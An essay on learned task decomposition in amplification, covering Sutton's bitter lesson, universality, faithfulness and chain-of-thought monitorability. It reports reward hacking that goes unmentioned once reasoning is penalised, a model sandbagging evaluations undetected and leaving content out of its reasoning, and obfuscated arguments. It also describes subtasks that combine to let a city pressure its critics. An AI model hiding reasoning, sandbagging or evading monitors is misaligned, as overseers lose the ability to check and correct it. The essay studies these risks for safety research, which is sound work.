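A developer can train a decomposer on human judgement or on results, and each approach has a drawback. Ought places machine-learning systems on a spectrum between the two. At one end, people can understand how the system divides a task and supervise each step. At the other, training optimises the whole system for its final results.

Rewarding a model for results removes the limit in the fourth premise. The model may find ways to split a task that nobody has thought of, and more computation lets it try more of them, as in the systems trained in 2026. But the reward then defines a good answer. If a developer rewards a transit planner for passenger satisfaction after one month, the model will learn to produce subquestions about what would please passengers in that month, and the reward gives it no incentive to produce any about maintenance in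 year 20.

Human supervision keeps maintenance on the list if H thinks it belongs there. But H may reject a better split because it looks strange, or may never think of it. The objection therefore still applies, at least to the parts of the task where a search would find better splits than H would choose.

Amplification is meant for tasks that have no external measure of quality. If they had one, nobody would need a human decomposition. This weakens the objection, because Sutton's four examples all come from fields where researchers could easily check results, using the outcome of a game, a transcript or a labelled photograph. The history of those fields is good evidence about what happens when methods compete on a shared score, but much weaker evidence about long-range forecasts or policy decisions, which Ought gives as examples of tasks without accessible outcomes.

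Developers can still compete on whatever they can measure. A system trained to maximise a rough proxy might attract more customers than one that answers as H would, even if its advice is worse in the long run. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that anyone who optimises for efficiency alone will probably get more of it than someone who also wants safety.

Another reader, Ofer, estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build an aligned, generally capable agent by a narrow version of amplification than to build an unrestricted one. He gave a 5 per cent chance that it would take at most twice as long, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long. These were personal guesses, and his main concern was the extra work of making distillation safe, which would be needed even if the splits were perfect.

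### Learning only to split efficiently

One compromise is to let H determine the right answer and use training to find a way to reach it with less computation. This is the closest parallel to AlphaZero, which learned to search fewer positions while the rules of the game still determined who won.

H could answer a sample of transit questions thoroughly, using 200 calls to X for each. The developer could then reward the decomposer for reaching the same recommendations with fewer calls. On these questions, its answers could never be better than H's. But if it needed only 20 calls, the developer could use the other 180 to consider more designs or look further ahead, which could eventually improve the answers too.

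Training may discard questions that rarely matter. Suppose the decomposer earns 1 point for agreeing with H and loses 0.001 points for every call. If asking about noise takes 30 calls and changes the recommendation in 2 per cent of cases, leaving it out saves 0.03 points and loses only 0.02 on average. Training would therefore favour never asking about noise, even for the few neighbourhoods where it should change the recommendation. A smaller penalty per call would prevent this, but the developer would have to know about the problem to choose the right penalty.

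This approach also relies on extrapolation. A faster method is most valuable on questions for which H's thorough method would take too long, but nobody can check agreement with H on those questions.

### Using human splits to judge answers

Human task decompositions could also be used only to judge answers, as in approval-based amplification, so X could find the answers by any method. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way.

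Human knowledge would then limit how well answers are judged, but not the search for them. This helps when good answers are easier to recognise than to find. But X could still find ways to get high ratings from H without giving good answers, and more computation would make it better at this.

Sutton's lesson may apply to the judging as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that rewards found by a language model's search can outperform rewards that people write. But someone has to observe the behaviour each reward produces to know which is better, and this can fail. In the same study, a model scored video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome it was supposed to judge. People noticed the problem when they inspected the clips, and the researchers rendered them again from better angles. The study cautions against relying on model feedback alone.

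### Building in only general operations

Meta-execution comes closer to following Sutton's advice. Its few fixed operations contain no knowledge of transit or any other subject. Recursive language models are similar, since their developers supply a way to run code and make further model calls.

Sutton's lesson doesn't rule out this kind of design. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes general mechanisms, which become more powerful with more computation, from attempts to encode knowledge of a particular subject. Its example of a general mechanism is the Transformer, which people designed without building in specific knowledge about language.

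Still, agents have to learn which operation to choose. If they learn from people, they pick up human habits of splitting tasks from the demonstrations. If they learn from rewards, the developer again needs a measure of success. General operations therefore keep the programmer's own theory of transit planning out of the system, but the developer still has to choose between reward and human judgement.

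The limit on how much each agent may read is a separate handicap. Developers would impose it for safety, and adding computation would not remove it.

### Whose knowledge does the lesson exclude?

Language models get much of their ability from text that people wrote, although the objection treats human knowledge and learning as rivals. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two common readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all researchers need, and the "soft" reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Rogers then asks whose knowledge is meant. Sutton wrote about knowledge that researchers build into their systems, which leaves open whether the lesson also covers knowledge a model absorbs from its training data.

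Sutton is undecided about this case. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience.

The distinction between human and learned decompositions is not sharp. A language model that splits a transit question into passengers, costs and disruption has probably learned to do so from what planners have written, and reward training then adjusts that method. A few thousand demonstrations from H would add only a little to the human knowledge already in the model, so it seems odd to object to the demonstrations alone.

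Rogers also argues that dependence on human knowledge is unavoidable when that knowledge is part of what a system has to model. A computer can generate as many games of chess as it needs, but Rogers points out that somebody has to write each text. Similarly, for human values, a simulation can't show how much a city's residents care about noise unless somebody finds out from them.

A human decomposition can therefore contain knowledge about both the goal and the method. When H insists that a comparison must cover noise, H is helping to define a good transit system, much as the rules of chess, which AlphaZero also needed, define checkmate. If H also insists on estimating tunnel costs one district at a time, that prescribes a method, and a trained model might well find a better one. Sutton's examples are evidence against building in methods, but none of them involved a system that had to discover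 its own goal.

H could try to supply only the first kind, by specifying which considerations an answer must cover and how to weigh them, and leave the rest to training. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Asking about "average waiting time" to measure good service, for instance, also implies that a few very long waits don't matter if most are short.

Another possible reply is that Sutton's lesson concerns how capable AI systems become, while amplification is meant to help people oversee them.

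Learning from experience might eventually settle some questions that now depend on H's judgement, including which of H's methods were limiting the system. But for tasks like transit planning, that experience comes very slowly.

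## Can people still understand a decomposition that a model has learned?

People can usually read the subquestions that today's models write, but have a harder time telling why those subquestions are enough to answer the original question. Reading them also reveals little about the computation inside the network. In 2026 tests, newer models could do more of their work without writing anything down.

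### Three things to understand

There are three things a person might understand about a decomposed answer:

- the steps: what each one says, and whether it is correct
- the reason: why the steps together answer the question
- the internal computation: what the network does when, after distillation, it answers in a single call

Suppose a model has learned to multiply two-digit numbers, and for 84 × 86 it writes:

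1. 8 × 9 = 72
2. 4 × 6 = 24
3. Write 24 after 72 to get 7,224.

The answer is right, and a schoolchild could check both products. But the steps don't show where the 9 came from, or why writing one product after the other should work. If all the practice problems resembled this one, such as 37 × 33 and 62 × 68, the model would get full marks. But on 84 × 87, the same method gives 72 and 28, which makes 7,228 instead of the correct 7,308.

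Some algebra gives the reason. If two numbers share the tens digit a and have units b and c, their product is 100a² + 10a(b + c) + bc. When b + c = 10, the first two terms add up to 100 × a × (a + 1), which is why the method multiplies 8 by 9. In 84 × 87 the units add up to 11, so the method's answer is 80 too low. Someone who has checked the steps, however carefully, can't predict which problems the method will get wrong unless they also know the algebra.

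After distillation, the model answers 7,224 immediately, and people can't tell from the old written steps whether it still multiplies 8 by 9 internally. Researchers found the pentagonal prism only by analyzing a network's internals.

Transit planning has no such algebra. A trained decomposer might generate questions about how many cafés are near each proposed stop, and recommend routes that turn out to be popular. A planner could verify every café count without knowing why the count matters. Perhaps cafés are a sign of busy streets, in which case the method will rate a stop beside a hospital too low.

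### Christiano's "comprehensible" model

In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano gave a reason to hope that people would understand more than the steps. He called amplification a potential way to learn a "comprehensible" model of the world. People do the optimisation themselves, deciding what to consider and how to combine it, so they understand how the model became good. In ordinary training, by contrast, an algorithm adjusts a network until its predictions improve, and nobody needs to know why.

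Christiano did not expect people to understand everything in such a model. It would still contain unexplained regularities, such as "when X happens, Y seems to happen after". A planner can use the fact that ridership dips after a fare rise without being able to explain the size of the dip.

Wei Dai asked how this property would survive distillation. Christiano replied that facts and models would be large trees of messages, as in meta-execution. Training compresses these trees, and a network learns to work with the compressed versions. People can unpack a compressed version back into messages to supervise the network.

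He suggested that an unpacked description of someone's values might include the claim that in a certain kind of situation the user mostly cares about one thing, but that this might change if the system could influence certain other things. Each of these terms would expand into a large subtree. In a transit plan, "residents mostly care about noise at night" might expand into an account of who was asked, which streets they live on and what would change their minds.

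Dai pointed out that the word "model" now covered both a data structure and the neural network that processes it. He asked what information the packing would lose. He also asked whether a simple translation system that used no outside database wouldn't be as opaque, once distilled, as a network trained directly on pairs of sentences.

Unpacking shows people the network's inputs and outputs, but not how it gets from one to the other. A supervisor could unpack 84, 86 and 7,224 and still not know whether the network had multiplied 8 by 9 as a step. If a learned program does the unpacking, it might also produce a sensible tree that omits a detail the network uses. One test would be to change a detail in the unpacked tree, compress the tree again and check whether the network's answer changes as it should.

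Christiano's argument also depends on people supplying the optimisation, which they do when H writes the splits or supervises the model that chooses them. In outcome-trained decomposition, the reward selects the splits, so people have no more insight into why the model improved than they have with any other network.

### Universality

Christiano later proposed that, regardless of the training method, the amplified overseer (H working with copies of X) should know everything X knows. He called this requirement *universality*.

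One way to make this precise is to imagine an observer who has heard the overseer's estimate of some quantity y and then learns what X internally believes about it. If the overseer already knew everything X knew, the second piece of information changes nothing:

expected y, given both estimates = the overseer's estimate

Suppose the overseer estimates that a tunnel will cost 400 million euros. X contains an estimate of 550 million, based on a soil pattern that it learned in training and that none of the subquestions revealed. If a sensible observer would raise the overseer's estimate after learning this, the overseer fails the test. A network has no labelled list of beliefs, so Christiano wanted the condition to hold for any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it.

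Universality allows a decomposer to split tasks differently from the way a person would. The café question could be acceptable if H can find out, with X's help, that cafés stand in for foot traffic and that the method fails near hospitals. Even a familiar list of subquestions could be unacceptable if the decomposer chose them because they tend to lead to the highest-reward answer and H can't discover this.

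This standard is hard to meet when a decomposer has drifted, like the one that compares transit designs only by cost. H would need to learn that the decomposer leaves out passengers, and why. But H investigates by asking copies of X, and if X also decides how to split H's questions about its own behaviour, those investigations may leave out the same things. H therefore needs a way to investigate that does not rely on the drifted decomposer, such as asking an earlier version of X or examining the network directly.

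Training can also store knowledge in X's weights that no subquestion reveals, much as splitting a translation into small pieces loses the translator's tacit knowledge. The more a learned decomposition depends on such knowledge, the harder it is for the overseer to follow.

### Understanding "in principle"

Reppert and colleagues more modestly hope to build tools that let people always understand "in principle" how a model solves a complex task, even if machines eventually do almost all of the decomposing and supervising.

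Their own tool, ICE, records the inputs and outputs of every call in a run, including the exact prompts. It displays the calls as a tree that a developer can open one branch at a time, and it handles runs with thousands of calls. At one minute per call, a person would need 167 hours to read a run with 10,000 calls, about a month of full-time work. In practice, models would do most of the reading, and people would open the branches that looked suspicious.

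"In principle" could mean that every step is available in plain language, and a good record can provide that. It could also mean that someone who read the whole record would understand why the steps answer the question, which no recording tool can guarantee. A reader could spend the month on the café method and still not know why it works.

People may understand a decomposition better by asking the model questions than by reading the decomposition. Reppert and colleagues cite experiments by Xie and colleagues (2022) in which people who could ask a language model subquestions became better at judging when it was right. They also cite research on mathematics problems in which feedback on each step made the steps more correct and easier to interpret than feedback on final answers alone, but required more labels.

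The compute needed to run complex decompositions makes it harder to keep them readable. Reppert and colleagues list distillation among the ways to reduce that compute, but distillation removes the steps that people were supposed to read. Even the procedures that Reppert and colleagues wrote by hand compromised between splits that improved the score and splits that reflected ideal reasoning.

### Do the written steps determine the answer?

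A readable record helps only if the model's answer depends on it. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether decomposition makes reasoning more faithful, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared three methods:

- The model reasons step by step before answering, which is known as a *chain of thought*.
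- The model writes subquestions and answers them all in one context.
- The model writes subquestions, and separate copies answer them without seeing the original question.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the reasoning. They also planted misleading cues, such as example questions whose correct answer was always option A. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning, but somewhat lower accuracy than an ordinary chain of thought.

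Of the faithfulness research discussed here, this experiment is closest to amplification. A copy that never sees the main question can't adjust its answer to fit a conclusion the model has already reached. But the models were following prompts and had not been rewarded for how they split questions. A trained decomposer could learn to put the conclusion into the subquestion, as in "Why is design B, which residents prefer, cheaper to maintain?" The subquestion would then indicate which answer was wanted. The call that combines the subanswers could also ignore them, because it sees the main question.

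Many later studies examine *monitorability* instead. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model's reasoning can be monitorable without fully explaining how it reached its answer, as long as it reveals what matters.

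*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a model is easier to monitor when it is asked follow-up questions and the monitor can see how the model reasons about them. In a tree of agents, a monitor could ask a parent agent why it needed a café count. Because the parent would answer after the fact, it might give a plausible justification instead of the real reason.

### Does reward training keep the reasoning readable?

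In 2025, many researchers saw models' written reasoning as a promising way to oversee AI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that the ability to do so might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

Strange vocabulary is one sign that a model's reasoning is becoming hard to understand. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, describes the work of Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. During training, words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common in the reasoning than in normal English. Schoen estimates that these words keep something close to their usual meaning about a third of the time. The rest of the time, he says, nobody can be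 sure what they mean. He thinks this happens because nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English.

Subquestions are under a little more pressure to be clear, because the copy that receives one may have no other information. But the sender and the receiver are copies of the same model. If both have learned to use "marinade" in the same odd way, the subquestion will work well between them and still be meaningless to a person.

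Models can also learn to control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models were poor at this, which makes it harder for them to hide things from a monitor. Later that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had seen no evidence of *steganographic* reasoning, which hides a message inside text that appears to be about something else.

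OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls this control an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so.

Rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning appears particularly risky. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a small experiment from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. When training put pressure on the model's written thoughts, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common. Counting those words would therefore have wrongly suggested that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4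 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

This matters for methods that base rewards on the wording of subtasks. If a judge penalises a suspicious subquestion, the model may learn a better way to split the task, or it may do the suspicious part itself and delegate only the rest. Google's experiment didn't involve delegation, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

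Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's answer. They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always lets the reader predict the answer, about half a bit if it lets them predict it 90 per cent of the time, and zero if it doesn't help.

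The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The reward needs no labels or monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular judge.

A similar reward might make a decomposer's subquestions and subanswers more informative about its final answer, but it would be less help in judging whether the split was good. In the multiplication trick, for example, anyone who reads 72 and 28 in the steps can predict that the model will answer 7,228.

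### How much can a model do without writing?

AISI published new test results on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this matters because it is now typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

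凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

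*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar, independent estimate. The task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra improved most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as following a chain of look-ups. Earlier models would have needed to write out the steps of these tasks.

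A subquestion only has to be small enough for a copy of the model to answer in one call. Suppose a task would take a person eight hours. If a copy can do six minutes' worth of that work in one call without writing out its reasoning, the model has to split the task into about 80 pieces. If a copy can do 40 minutes' worth, the model needs only 12. A person checking the record would then see far fewer intermediate results, and each would rest on more reasoning that nobody can read.

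A developer could require smaller pieces, but this would make the process slower. A model required to write 80 subquestions may still not use the answers, and it needs them less if it can do 40 minutes of work internally. A researcher could check this with the faithfulness tests from 2023, by changing one subanswer and seeing whether the final answer changes too.

### When harmless parts combine

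Suppose a transit agent has to get a new line approved, and asks three copies of itself these questions:

- Which residents spoke against the line at public meetings?
- Who employs them?
- Which of those employers depend on contracts with the city?

All three answers are in public records, and a copy that sees only one of the questions has no reason to refuse. With all three answers, the city would know whom it could pressure to silence its critics. A person who checked each step separately might approve all of them.

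Christiano had made a similar point about meta-execution. In his exchange with Dai, he added that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that alignment doesn't automatically survive amplification. He hoped to show by induction that it can. If each copy is trying to help and consults only copies that are also trying to help, perhaps the group can be trusted too, but he acknowledged that the argument isn't trivial. If it failed, he saw two possible repairs, which were to require some stronger property of each agent or to change how the agents work together. Dai summed up the first as hoping that amplification preserves alignment plus some currently unknown X.

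*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, discusses a similar problem inside neural networks. Someone who examined a network one neuron at a time would never find deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and any deception would come from how the neurons interact. The essay concludes that the pieces have to be simple and also unable to "conspire". It suggests preventing this by requiring the pieces to be independent of one another.

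A total cost estimate is more accurate when the errors in its parts are independent. Suppose 100 copies each estimate the cost of one part of a transit line, and each is wrong by one million euros. If the errors are independent, many cancel out and the total is typically wrong by about ten million. If they are all in the same direction, the total is wrong by 100 million, which could easily change which design looks cheaper. Checking the estimates one at a time would show only million-euro errors in both cases.

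Copies of one model share the same weights and probably many of the same errors, so they are not independent. A developer could give some of the parts to a different model or compare the total with an estimate made another way.

Another reply is that the system could examine the combination itself before acting. It could ask what someone could do with all three answers about the residents, or whether the plan would make it harder for people to object. This works if the question fits into one context, or if the system can split it without losing the connection between the parts. In a very large tree, Ought's worry about examining the whole in small pieces applies. Training on outcomes may also remove the check, as it could remove questions about noise.

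### When nobody can find the flaw

In other cases, people know that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Suppose a model produces an argument by decomposition that a 600-digit number N is prime. N is prime if nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The model splits this range in half, then keeps halving the pieces, for 20 rounds in total. This produces 1,048,576 smaller ranges, each still far too large to search. For every range, a copy of the model returns the answer that it contains no divisor of N.

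Suppose that N is the product of two different primes. Exactly one of those answers is then wrong, so the conclusion is false, even though the other 1,048,575 answers are right, every step is easy to read, and it's clear why the steps would prove the claim if they were all correct. A quick arithmetic test can show that N isn't prime without revealing its factors, so an expert could be certain that the argument contains an error but not know which range it is in. Spot checks wouldn't help, because a checker who picked the right range still couldn't find the divisor.

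Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after experiments in which people played AI debaters. A dishonest debater could build a long argument whose flaw neither side could locate, and the judge had no good way to tell it from an honest one. Learned decomposition has the same problem, because a model rewarded when H accepts all of its steps may learn to favour such arguments, even if nothing in the training was meant to encourage deception.

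One reply is that the overseer can try a different decomposition. The arithmetic test settles the question about N in a few steps, and an overseer who always asks for a second method would catch the error. But there may be no second method for a question such as how much traffic a city will have in 30 years.

Another reply is to ask each copy for a probability instead of a yes or no. If each copy says there is a one-in-a-million chance that its range contains a divisor, the overseer can add these up and see that the total is about one expected divisor, so the argument no longer supports a confident conclusion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed a form of debate along these lines in 2025. One AI splits a claim into parts, and a second gives a probability for each part. The first must then choose a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If nobody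 can locate the flaw, the first AI can't identify the wrong probability either, so it gains nothing by hiding a flaw.

The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Some honest arguments fail this condition, including long calculations in which a single wrong step makes the result wrong. A system that rejected all such arguments would be safer against obfuscation but would also lose some correct answers.

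A network's weights could be obfuscated too. The ARC essay notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no efficient study of its code reveals more than its outputs for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could work out its method from the finished network. The essay proposes watching training and noting each new structure as it forms in the weights.

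For a learned decomposer, this would mean studying each change in how it splits tasks when it first appears, while the previous version is still available for comparison. Researchers don't yet know how to do the equivalent for the weights. According to the essay, they don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of the problem.
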